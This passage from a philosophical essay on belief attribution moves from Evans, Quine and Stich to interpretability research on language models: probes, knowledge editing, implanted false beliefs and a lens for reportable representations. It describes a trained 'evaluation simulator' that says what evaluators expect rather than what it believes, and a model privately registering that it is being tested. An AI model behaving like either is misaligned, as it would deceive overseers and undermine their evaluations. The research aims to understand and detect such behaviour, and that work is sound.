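This is modest evidence that stability adds something to strength, and the exact values depend on how one estimates the probabilities. But the distinction helps in deciding what to revise. If Colin gives up his belief in the £500 limit as soon as someone mentions standing orders, he may still have held it firmly until then, so the theorist need not conclude that he never believed it, or even that he was unsure. High stability is not a virtue in itself. Dies and colleagues note that a false belief that survived all contrary evidence would be very stable.

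### Avoiding ad hoc revisions

A revision is ad hoc if its only merit is that it removes the failure that prompted it. For example, the theorist could add "except for this invoice" to Colin's belief about the limit. This would fit his answer but wouldn't help predict his answer about the next invoice.

One safeguard is to count what each revision adds. An exception for standing orders adds one clause to one belief. Splitting Colin's beliefs into fragments adds a second belief base and a list of the situations in which he uses each. Attributing insincerity adds a motive, and attributing a slip adds a cause and a rate of error. These additions have no common unit, so the count cannot settle every comparison, but it does show when a theorist is adding a new assumption to explain each new answer.

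The other safeguard is to write down, before looking, a new prediction that at least one rival revision does not make. Suppose the theorist predicts that Colin will send every invoice over £500 for approval except standing orders, which he will pass. Over the next month he handles 40 invoices above the limit, of which 12 are standing orders. He sends 27 of the 28 others for approval, and one of the standing orders. The original characterisation predicted that he would send all 40, and was right about 28. The revised one was right about 38. If he were meant to send them all but slipped once in twenty invoices, about two would have gone unsent, but 12 did.

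The theorist would do better to treat the two remaining errors as slips, unless they turn out to have something in common, even though adding another exception for each would get all 40 right. If none of the seven revisions had predicted anything new that came true, the theorist could have kept the original characterisation for now and recorded Colin's answer as unexplained.

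## Choosing between characterisations that predict the same behaviour

The theorist could test the explanations of Colin's answer because they made different predictions about which invoices he would send for approval. Other characterisations predict the same behaviour. Suppose a clerk at a parcel depot can quote the right price for ten sizes of parcel to ten zones. One theorist credits her with 100 beliefs, one for each price. Another credits her with 20 beliefs, one about the charge for each size and one about the charge for each zone, and a generating rule that adds the two charges. Both theorists correctly predict every price she quotes, so asking her for those prices can't show which description is correct.

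The clerk could probably tell them how she does it, but speakers cannot explain how they apply their grammar. This is why most of the debate about this problem has been about language.

### Quine's challenge to Chomsky

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that speakers unconsciously know a particular set of grammatical rules, which linguists should try to discover. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asked what could make one set of rules the right one if another set yields exactly the same sentences.

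Quine imagined two English grammars that predict the same behaviour, one in the style of the old Latin grammarians and the other more streamlined. The boys at one Danish school learn English from the first, the boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, because both describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. In Quine's sense, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it, and it is a cause of what they do. Both grammars also fit the behaviour of native speakers, but neither guides it, apart from a few rules they learned at school.

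Chomsky needs something between fitting and guiding, namely rules that native speakers follow without being able to state them. Quine agreed that speakers must have an unconscious habit of building sentences out of parts, since they can produce an unlimited number. He did not deny that they might follow one set of rules rather than an equivalent one, but he asked what evidence would show which set they follow. Judgements about which sentences are grammatical cannot show this, because equivalent sets allow exactly the same sentences.

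Asking speakers about the rules doesn't help either. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. If we ask speakers which parts are real, we don't yet understand our own question, because we still lack a test of what makes a part real. Quine thought a better test might be which inferences or transformations of a sentence speakers will accept.

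Chomsky replied that linguists are in the same position as other scientists, whose data always fit more than one theory. Grammars that generate the same sentences can still differ about other facts, and linguists may use any of those facts to choose between the grammars. For example, English speakers hear two meanings in "old men and women", depending on whether the women are old too. A grammar that groups the words in only one way doesn't easily explain this, even if it generates the phrase. Chomsky also allowed evidence from other languages. If all children begin with the same innate capacity for language, a fact about Japanese can count against a grammar of English.

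King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that this reply succeeded, but argues that it did not. King prefers an approach from the philosopher Michael Devitt, who separates the rules that describe the structure of sentences from the rules that speakers use to process them. On this approach, a linguist could be right about the structure of English without showing how speakers process it. Chomsky's reply seems to establish that more evidence is possible in principle, but it doesn't specify what to look for when two particular sets of rules agree on every sentence and its meaning.

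### Evans's hundred-sentence language

The philosopher Gareth Evans answered that question using a language with only 100 sentences. Each sentence combines one of ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) with one of ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). The name *a* stands for John, and *F* applies to whatever is bald, so *Fa* means that John is bald.

One theory of this language lists the meanings of the 100 sentences. Another lists the meanings of the 20 words and adds the rule that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name stands for. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories.

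Evans proposed that knowing either theory tacitly means having a certain set of dispositions. For example, a speaker tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if she is disposed, whenever she hears *a* with a predicate whose meaning she tacitly knows, to take the sentence to be true if and only if the predicate applies to John. Evans took this disposition to be a single state of the speaker that helps to cause her responses to all ten sentences containing *a*. Regularly responding in this way is not enough, since a speaker who had learned all 100 sentences separately would do so too. The theory of words therefore requires 20 such states, with two involved in each sentence and each involved in ten sentences, while the list requires 100 separate states.

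The theories now make different predictions about how a speaker's understanding will change. Evans described the first two tests in this table, and the third is a natural extension of them.

| What happens | If she knows the list | If she knows the words and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| She understands the 25 sentences made from five names and five predicates, and learns two sentences with a sixth name | She understands no others | She also understands the other three sentences that combine the new name with predicates she knows |
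| She stops understanding *Fa* but still understands other sentences with *F* | She may still understand the other nine sentences with *a* | She no longer understands any sentence with *a* |
| Someone convinces her that *Fa* means that Simon is bald | She still takes the other nine sentences with *a* to be about John | She takes all ten to be about Simon |

A speaker who knows the words and the rule can learn the language much faster. After hearing 19 sentences, which combine one name with all ten predicates and one predicate with all ten names, she may be able to work out the other 81. The pattern of loss can be just as informative. If a speaker with 100 separate states forgot ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten shared a word would be about one in 870 billion.

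However, the losses might have another explanation, because a speaker who has forgotten who John is will lose all ten sentences about him even if she learned each one separately. The theorist therefore has to check that she can still recognise John and talk about him in another language. Learning raises a similar problem, because a speaker who knows only the list might notice the pattern and deliberately work out what a new sentence means. Evans accepted that understanding new sentences does not refute the list. But the other theory predicts that she will understand exactly those three new sentences, while the list needs an extra assumption to explain it.

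Quine also suggested testing how speakers hear a sentence. In one such test, psychologists play a click during a recording and ask listeners when it came. If listeners tend to place it between AB and C when it came earlier or later, they probably hear AB as a unit.

A theorist could test the parcel clerk in a similar way by telling her the price of sending one size of parcel to a new zone. If she has been adding two charges, she can work out the other nine prices for that zone, but if she has memorised 100 prices, someone will have to tell her the other nine.

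### A common cause and Wright's doubts

Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general requirement, which he called causal systematicity. Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that the theorist starts with a group of inputs and outputs that share a pattern, such as the ten sentences containing *a*. The system is causally systematic with respect to that pattern if a single mechanism inside it helps produce all those outputs. A system with a separate cause for each output only conforms to the pattern, even if it performs perfectly.

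Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, agrees that evidence about learning and loss would be significant, but doubts that it favours the theory of words. A theorist could keep the list of 100 sentence meanings and add causal claims, for instance that one brain state is involved in understanding every sentence containing *a*. The list and the added claims would describe both what the speaker understands and how the causes of her understanding are arranged, without saying that any state of hers carries the information that *a* stands for John.

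One possible answer comes from the last test in the table. The expanded list lets the theorist predict that the ten sentences will tend to change together, but not what they will mean afterwards. To predict that they will all be about Simon, the theorist has to say what the shared state contributes to each sentence. The obvious way to do this is to say that the state used to connect *a* with John and now connects it with Simon. Wright could add this to the causal claims, but the expanded list would then contain the information he wanted to leave out.

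He also points out that the theory of words has 21 parts, counting the rule of combination, whereas Evans requires only 20 states. A speaker who has the right dispositions for all the names and predicates already understands the sentences they form, so the rule adds nothing. This may be because Evans's language is so simple. If it also had a construction *aF*, meaning that John is not bald, a speaker might stop understanding that construction but still understand the original one, which would be a reason to credit her with a separate state for each.

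Wright also objects that the definitions are circular. Evans defines knowing a name by how the speaker treats the predicates she knows, and knowing a predicate by how she treats the names she knows. Wright admits that this matches our ordinary idea of understanding a word, but he expects a description of a disposition to specify what it is a disposition to do, and when, without relying on another disposition that is defined in terms of the first.

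Wright prefers to compare speakers to homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon gets home from an unfamiliar place, we could write a program that uses what the bird can sense there to work out which way to fly. We could then ask how the pigeon's brain carries out such a program, without supposing that the pigeon believes anything in it. The parts of the program need not correspond one to one with states of the brain. This makes the theory more flexible, but it weakens the link between the theory's parts and what a speaker can lose separately, and Evans relied on that link to answer Quine. Wright admits that philosophers still need to explain what it means for a system to embody information.

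### Are these states beliefs?

If the tests support the theory of words, the theorist might want to put "*a* stands for John" in the speaker's belief base. Evans thought this would be a mistake, and explained why by comparing a rat with a man.

A rat that was once made ill by a food now avoids it. A man who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but he may also keep it away from his family, give it to an enemy, or eat a little every day because he thinks this will make him immune. His belief can serve any number of projects, depending on what else he believes and wants, whereas the rat's state leads only to avoidance. Wright remarks that we might take the idea of a rat's belief more seriously if the rat put some of the food in an experimenter's teacup.

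Evans thought that tacit knowledge of what a word means is like the rat's state, because a speaker uses it only to speak and to understand what others say. Wright asks which desire combines with this knowledge to produce her understanding of a sentence, and what she would do with it if she wanted something else, but he can find no answer. But once she knows explicitly that *a* stands for John, she can use this to lie, teach someone the language or win a bet. Wright suspects that Evans's argument is decisive.

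By this standard, McCarthy's thermostat has no beliefs either, because its state only controls the heating. McCarthy could reply that he never claimed it had the kind of beliefs people have. But a theorist who uses "belief" for both thermostats and people should say how many projects the state can serve in each case.

### Stich's two marks

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) uses two criteria to draw a similar distinction between beliefs and the subdoxastic states that help produce them. People can normally become conscious of their beliefs and report them, but they have no such access to their subdoxastic states. A belief can also combine with almost any other to produce new beliefs, while a subdoxastic state is largely isolated from general reasoning.

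An experiment by the vision scientist Béla Julesz illustrates both marks. He showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, the pattern looked flat. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part appeared in front of the rest or behind it. People could say that some dots looked nearer, but not why. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but they could not report it or use it to reason about anything else.

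Stich tests for isolation with an example from grammar. Suppose your brain stores a grammatical rule, and you come to believe that if English has this rule, then Chomsky is mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule is not available for that inference. A linguist who believes that English has the rule will draw the conclusion at once. Another linguist might deny that English has the rule while her own speech depends on it, and nobody would accuse her of contradicting herself.

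The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina. He thought that whatever we use as a premise in an inference is a belief, so states like the one in Julesz's experiment would be beliefs. Stich agrees that perception may well involve inference, but rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in it. The disagreement is not only about words, because even if Harman's use of "belief" became standard, psychologists would still need another word for the states that people can report and reason with freely.

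### Hard cases for the two marks

The marks do not always classify a state clearly. In experiments by the psychologist Eckhard Hess, men saw two photographs of the same girl, identical except that he had retouched one to enlarge her pupils. They found her more attractive in that one, but couldn't say why and generally couldn't find any difference between the two. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if someone had pointed them out, so the information does not seem completely closed to consciousness.

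Stich thinks that such a prompt would create a new belief rather than uncover an old one, because the original state was isolated from the man's beliefs. A man who believed that a woman's pupils and earlobes were both larger in one photograph could conclude that several of her features were larger, but a man who believed this only of her earlobes, and merely found her more attractive, would not. In this case we have to rely mainly on the second mark, inferential integration, to decide whether he had a belief about her pupils.

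Repressed beliefs are a problem for the first mark because people cannot report them. Stich replies that people would have access to such a belief if some mechanism were not blocking it, whereas they lack access to the rules of grammar even though nothing blocks it. That seems right in principle, but an outside observer hears the same sincere denial in either case. The second mark is again more useful. If a man denies resenting his brother but forgets his birthday, doubts his good news and votes against him on a committee, the supposed belief that his brother has wronged him affects much more than one kind of task.

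The opposite case is a state that someone can report but does not reason with. A blog post that shares Stich's title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines a person who is disposed to judge that a syntactic principle is true, and believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. One missed inference does not rule out a belief. Tom believed that Nadia was at home even though he failed to conclude that her car was in the drive. But if the person never used the principle in any inference, she would be more like a clerk who can recite the £500 limit but never acts on it, and there would be a much weaker case for saying she believes the principle.

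Fragmented beliefs are also isolated to some extent, but a person can use each fragment for many purposes, and considering the premises together often leads her to combine them. Telling her that her visual system has registered a shift of the dots would only give her a belief about that visual state, without connecting the state itself to the rest of her reasoning.

The first mark is of little use for animals, because they cannot report anything, so an observer has to rely on how flexibly an animal uses the information. Flexibility is a matter of degree, so there may be no exact point at which a subdoxastic state becomes a belief. It seems better to record which tasks the information affects than to insist on either label.

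### Can language models have tacit knowledge?

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, though Davies denied that neural networks of the kind he studied could have it. Budding's use of the term differs from that of linguists, because a model can state the facts she discusses, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. She calls this knowledge tacit because nobody can simply read it off the network, as one could read a sentence in a database.

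Davies set three conditions:

- The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings that the theorist can describe.
- The system must be causally systematic with respect to a pattern in those meanings. For example, one mechanism should help to produce all of its answers about where the Eiffel Tower is.
- Inputs that belong to the same pattern must share some physical property that brings this mechanism into play. Davies called this syntactic structure, although it has nothing to do with grammar.

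He thought neural networks fail the last condition. The networks he had in mind represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with the context. "Coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases may not share any property that could trigger the same mechanism.

Budding replies that Davies's condition is too strict. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. She thinks it is enough that inputs with similar meanings have similar embeddings and that the model then processes them with the same mechanism. A good reason to relax the condition is that, under Davies's version, a network that correctly answers questions it has never seen would lack tacit knowledge, just as a table of memorised answers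 does.

But similarity alone does not show that a model handles inputs with the same mechanism. "Eiffel Tower" and "Brandenburg Gate" both name famous landmarks and probably have fairly similar embeddings, yet a model has to answer "Paris" for one and "Berlin" for the other. Experiments therefore have to test whether the model uses the same mechanism for all its inputs about the Eiffel Tower, and Budding accepts that this is difficult to confirm.

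Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of GPT-J, an early language model. They changed some of the model's weights so that it would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model then usually gave the new location when they worded the prompt differently, and its answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same. The theory of words predicts the same pattern when someone corrects a speaker about *Fa*. Budding argues that if the model had stored a separate answer for each wording, the change should have affected only one of those answers.

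That conclusion may not follow. Suppose a speaker has learned all 100 of Evans's sentences separately, and someone gives her a note saying that *a* now stands for Simon. She may reinterpret all ten sentences containing *a*, but only because the note supplies a common cause that was not there before. Similarly, Meng and colleagues may have added a strong new association that overrides many separate ones. Removing information would be a better test. The model would show the pattern of loss Evans described if disabling one mechanism made it lose the tower's location in every wording, and little else.

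Budding mentions other reasons for caution. The changes did not always carry over to new wordings, and sometimes affected unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that changing the model in other places worked about as well as changing it where the first study had located the fact. The information may be spread over several layers, or the same units may be involved in many facts. Budding also had results from only one early model. She thinks it reasonable to expect the same of later ones, but she did not test any. She calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. It seems to make a common cause more likely without showing where that cause is, or that there is only one.

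Budding leaves open whether such knowledge amounts to belief. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the model "moved" the Eiffel Tower to Berlin and its output then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there, so the new information affected more than its answers to direct questions about the tower's location. A theorist could go further by applying Stich's test to a model edited to place the tower in Rome. She could tell the model that if the tower is in Rome, a certain guidebook is out of date, and then ask about the guidebook without first asking where the tower is.

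## Looking inside a system that cannot report what it holds

The guidebook test checks for a belief through its effects on a model's other answers. It would be simpler to train the model to say what it believes and then ask it, but developers cannot reward honesty directly. They train language models partly by rewarding some answers more than others. An honest answer is one that matches the model's belief, which developers cannot see, so they can only reward answers they judge to be true and hope the model learns to be honest.

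### Why rewarding true answers may not produce honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses this plan with the example of an AI weather reporter. The reporter receives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed from a weather station and answers questions about the weather, including sunshine, which the station does not measure. The developers asking the questions see only the same three figures, so sunshine is "latent", meaning hidden from them. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the reporter considers most likely. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal is honest but not truthful.

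Suppose an evaluator gives the reporter a point whenever its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. A reporter could earn every point by answering honestly and being right, or by working out what the evaluator would judge to be true and saying that. The second kind of reporter is an evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that checks computer code, but a weather example also shows it. Suppose the evaluator assumes that warm, dry days are sunny and all others are dull, and that this happens to be right on all 1,000 days used in training. Both kinds of reporter score 1,000. Suppose both have also learned from other data that cold, dry, still days in January are usually clear. Asked about such a day, the honest reporter says that the sun was shining, while the simulator says that it wasn't.

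Their main theorem generalises this. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, and the training procedure does not favour any one of the systems that answer optimally in training. The procedure may then produce the simulator, because saying what is most likely true and saying what the evaluator will think lead to the same answers throughout training, and so earn the same reward.

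Predictable mistakes by the evaluator in training favour the simulator over the honest reporter. If 50 of the 1,000 days are cold and bright, and the evaluator marks "sunny" wrong on all of them, the honest reporter scores 950 and the simulator still scores 1,000. Every system that gets the best possible training score is then a simulator, according to a second theorem. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the reporter cannot learn to predict them.

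Despite the title of the paper, the main theorem shows only that training *may* produce a simulator. This rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish how likely honesty is. The result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. A procedure is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Real training probably favours some solutions over others that earn the same reward, and if it reliably favoured honesty, the theorem would not apply. But the developers would need some reason other than the reporter's scores to think it did.

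The other assumptions mostly make the problem easier than it is. The reporter and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and every question is clearly about the value of one of them. The reporter is never wrong about what it observes. The evaluator understands how the weather works and lacks only information. The second theorem also requires that the best answers vary with conditions and that answers affect only the reward.

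Paying the woman to forecast rain accurately works only while she wants the money and someone is there to pay her. Developers want a system that stays honest after training, when nobody rewards its answers, so rewarding accuracy does not solve this problem. Because the theorem applies to feedback that depends only on behaviour, Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback that also draws on the system's internal workings.

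### How a probe works

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes the list at each of its layers. To build a probe, a researcher gives the model many statements she knows to be true or false and records the activations at one layer, usually at the end of each statement. She then trains a simple classifier to separate the true statements from the false ones using only the activations, without the words themselves.

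Suppose there were only two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, instead of thousands, and training produced the score *s* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂. The probe converts this score into a probability that the statement is true, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If "Paris is in France" produces activations of 1.5 and 1, the score is 2 and the probability is 88%. If "Paris is in Japan" produces −0.5 and 1, the score is −2 and the probability is 12%.

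A probe that classifies new statements correctly shows that the activations carry information related to truth, but not that the model uses that information. Similarly, a botanist can decode past rainfall from a tree's rings, although the tree does not use that information.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes by changing the model's activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a model advising someone who wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activations so that the probe classifies "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the information the probe decoded. If it produces gibberish, the shift may just have damaged the model.

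### Four standards, applied to an early probe

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. A probe that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023 shows why meeting one standard is not enough.

*Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model should know the truth, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. This is a form of the principle of charity limited to suitable questions, just as an interpreter would start by asking a foreigner about the rain and not about monetary policy. Azaria and Mitchell's probe did well on this criterion, with over 80% accuracy on common facts.

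*Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent, to survive rewording, and to extend to sentences built with "and" or "not". The probe failed this test. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations in earlier work, accuracy on common facts fell to 40–60%, about the level of guessing. Training the probe on some other negated sentences did not fix this. The probe may have detected that "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together, which is a good sign of truth only in sentences without negations.

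*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. We could test this by training the probe on cities and trying it on chemistry, but the probe's failure on negated statements about familiar subjects already suggests that it would not work on many others. This standard resembles Davies's common-cause requirement, but Herrmann and Levinstein defend it partly on practical grounds. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we could not decode its beliefs on subjects where we don't already know the answers.

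*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when producing its output. The probe's accuracy is no evidence of this, so the theorist would have to test it by changing the activations, as in the umbrella example. Even then, it is hard to say what the right change would be, because a deceptive model would need true beliefs as much as an honest one.

Other early work had complementary problems. In 2022 Burns and colleagues looked for a pattern in the activations that was consistent across statements and their negations, without labelling which statements were true. This method can be used even when nobody knows the answer. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, even if nobody knows which. But "most Westerners believe this" is also nearly consistent in this way, so consistency does not identify the model's own belief. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark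 changed activations along a supposed direction of truth to test whether the model used it, but found that the direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

A probe's accuracy does not show that it detects belief either. Researchers need statements whose truth is settled to train a probe, and among those statements, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are widely accepted or easy to verify online. These categories diverge on disputed questions, where a theorist would most like to know what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein turned to internal evidence because they doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs in language models, which cannot receive winnings from a bet. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this doubt was too pessimistic for the strongest recent models, but a theorist still has reason to want both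 behavioural and internal evidence.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

A model might hold information that its answers do not reveal. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing two kinds of method for scoring the same candidate answers. External methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, while internal methods can also use its activations. For each method, the paper defines the model's knowledge of a fact as the proportion of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

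One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
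| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Ranking the answers by the model's probability of producing them puts "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. Asking the model to check each answer gives a better ranking, but "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which does not count as correct. The probe ranks every pair correctly.

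Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model grade them, and added the right answer if it had not come up. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the probe ranked answers better than any external method for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%. With a gap of that size, if the best external method put 50% of the pairs in the right order, the probe would do so for 70%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, largely because Llama did well when asked to check answers. A theorist could therefore get some of the information that an open question misses by asking the model to check answers instead.

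For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one once the researchers added it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which included a less than 1% probability of the model producing the added answer. The model is in a similar position to the man who can no longer recall Konstantin's name but can pick it out of a list. A theorist who took 1,000 failures as proof that the model lacked the information would be wrong about these questions.

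### Is it the model's knowledge or the probe's?

The information about who makes the Volvo B58 bus must come from the model, not from the probe's training. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, chosen so they wouldn't give away the facts in the test, and it is too simple to do much more than weigh the model's activations.

The probe might have learned to detect which answers the model was most likely to give, because its examples of right answers were the model's default answers and its examples of wrong answers came from more random sampling. But a probe that did this would rank an answer the model never gives near the bottom, so this cannot explain the most striking cases. The probe might instead have responded to wording, since the added answers came from a database and may have been more formally worded than the model's own attempts. Adding wrong answers from the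 same database could test this.

Even if the information comes from the model, the probe may be producing the ranking. The model may carry several clues about the bus without combining them as the probe does, in which case it does not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. It seems safer to say that the model holds information from which the answer can be recovered than to say that it believes the answer. The scores in the table support this caution. The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, so it would classify all six answers as wrong, although it ranks them perfectly.

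Using this information has also improved accuracy only modestly so far. Choosing the answer the probe ranks highest, instead of the model's default answer, raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have risen to 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

### Implanting false beliefs

A theorist could check a method of attribution by trying it on a system whose beliefs are already known. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* They gave language models false beliefs and tested how far those beliefs behaved like genuine ones. In one case, they tried to make a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F.

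They used three methods to implant false claims. The first was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation. The second was editing particular weights, as in the experiments that changed where a model placed the Eiffel Tower. The third was training the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbooks, written as if the false claim were true. In the main experiments, they implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

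The researchers first tested whether a claim affected other tasks. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate the bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Instructions and documents both generally produced answers that fitted the false claim, while editing mostly did not. The researchers then challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false, asking them to find errors in a text that made the claim, or having another model argue against it for four turns. Models that had only received an instruction often gave the claim up. Those trained on documents mostly kept it, except when it contradicted basic science or history.

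A standard truth probe did not detect this difference. For most claims, it classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false, whether the model had received an instruction or trained on documents. A theorist relying on the probe would therefore have attributed the same belief to a model that abandoned it under challenge and one that defended it.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that the instructed models did not genuinely believe the claims. The probe may still have been right. Dies and colleagues distinguish a belief's strength from its stability, and an instructed model could have a strong belief with little stability. The results do not settle which description is better, but they show that a theorist needs to test whether a belief holds up when challenged, as well as decode it.

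Slocum and colleagues also tried a more demanding probe. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, added 20 claims that they had not implanted, and trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects before testing it on the last. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but not the most plausible ones implanted by training on documents. The probe may have detected that the model secretly disbelieved the claims it was defending, or it may have detected traces of the generated documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise. Slocum and colleagues accept that distinguishing an implanted claim from genuine knowledge does not show that the model disbelieves the claim.

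The experiment is a limited check on methods of attribution because the researchers know what they trained a model on, but not what it came to believe. The model trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like Colin, who could recite the £500 limit and still ignore it when approving payments, it may have had no single belief for a method to find.

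### Which contents can a model put into words?

Researchers train probes to detect specific information. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues instead asked which of a model's representations the model could put into words. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final activations, at that word or any later one. For each layer it uses the average

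*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer),

where *h* stands for the activations and the average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying the current activations by *J* and applying the model's own last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones that these activations would, on average, dispose the model to say. Averaging matters because it separates what the model is ready to say, if the occasion arises, from what happens to come next in one sentence.

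The lens can show words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider". When the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Unlike an accurate probe alone, these swaps provide evidence that the model uses the intermediate step to reach its answer.

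Gurnee and colleagues recorded how the model represented various concepts and split each representation into a reportable part, which the lens could express, and a remainder. The reportable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and tried to make it name a different one. Swapping the reportable parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 5%. The smaller effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the reportable part at later layers.

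Other information guides behaviour without passing through the reportable part. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the reportable part. When asked, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens had also shown "Spanish" during this continuation task, so a theorist who only decoded the word would have wrongly assumed that the model was using that representation to choose its language.

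In another test, the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. When they changed the forties to sixties in the reportable part, the model answered 65 but still broke its lines in the same place.

These results resemble Stich's distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states, because his two marks of belief, reportability and inferential integration, also tend to occur together in the model. Replacing "France" with "China" in the reportable part could change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But the integration was far from complete, as such swaps produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months,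 animals and numbers.

People looking at Julesz's dots, one of Stich's examples, could not report the shift between the two patterns however often someone asked. The line widths differ because a question was enough to put them into a form the model could report. A theorist who hears "46" therefore cannot conclude that the model already held the number in that form before the question.

A system may also leave unsaid something it could report. During some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model had not said that it suspected a test. A theorist might use the lens to find such unspoken assessments, then check them by changing the activations. But Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as imperfect. It covers only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, which excludes many names and phrases, and its results are mostly unreadable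 in roughly the first third of the layers. A concept that doesn't appear in the results may still be present in a form the lens cannot show.

### Chalmers's thought log

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers sets the more ambitious goal of describing a system's workings in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting the window open. For him, the central challenge is "thought logging", or building a tool that records a system's relevant attitudes as they change. A log could be limited to the beliefs and goals the system uses in a task, and the theorist could use the generating rule to derive the rest.

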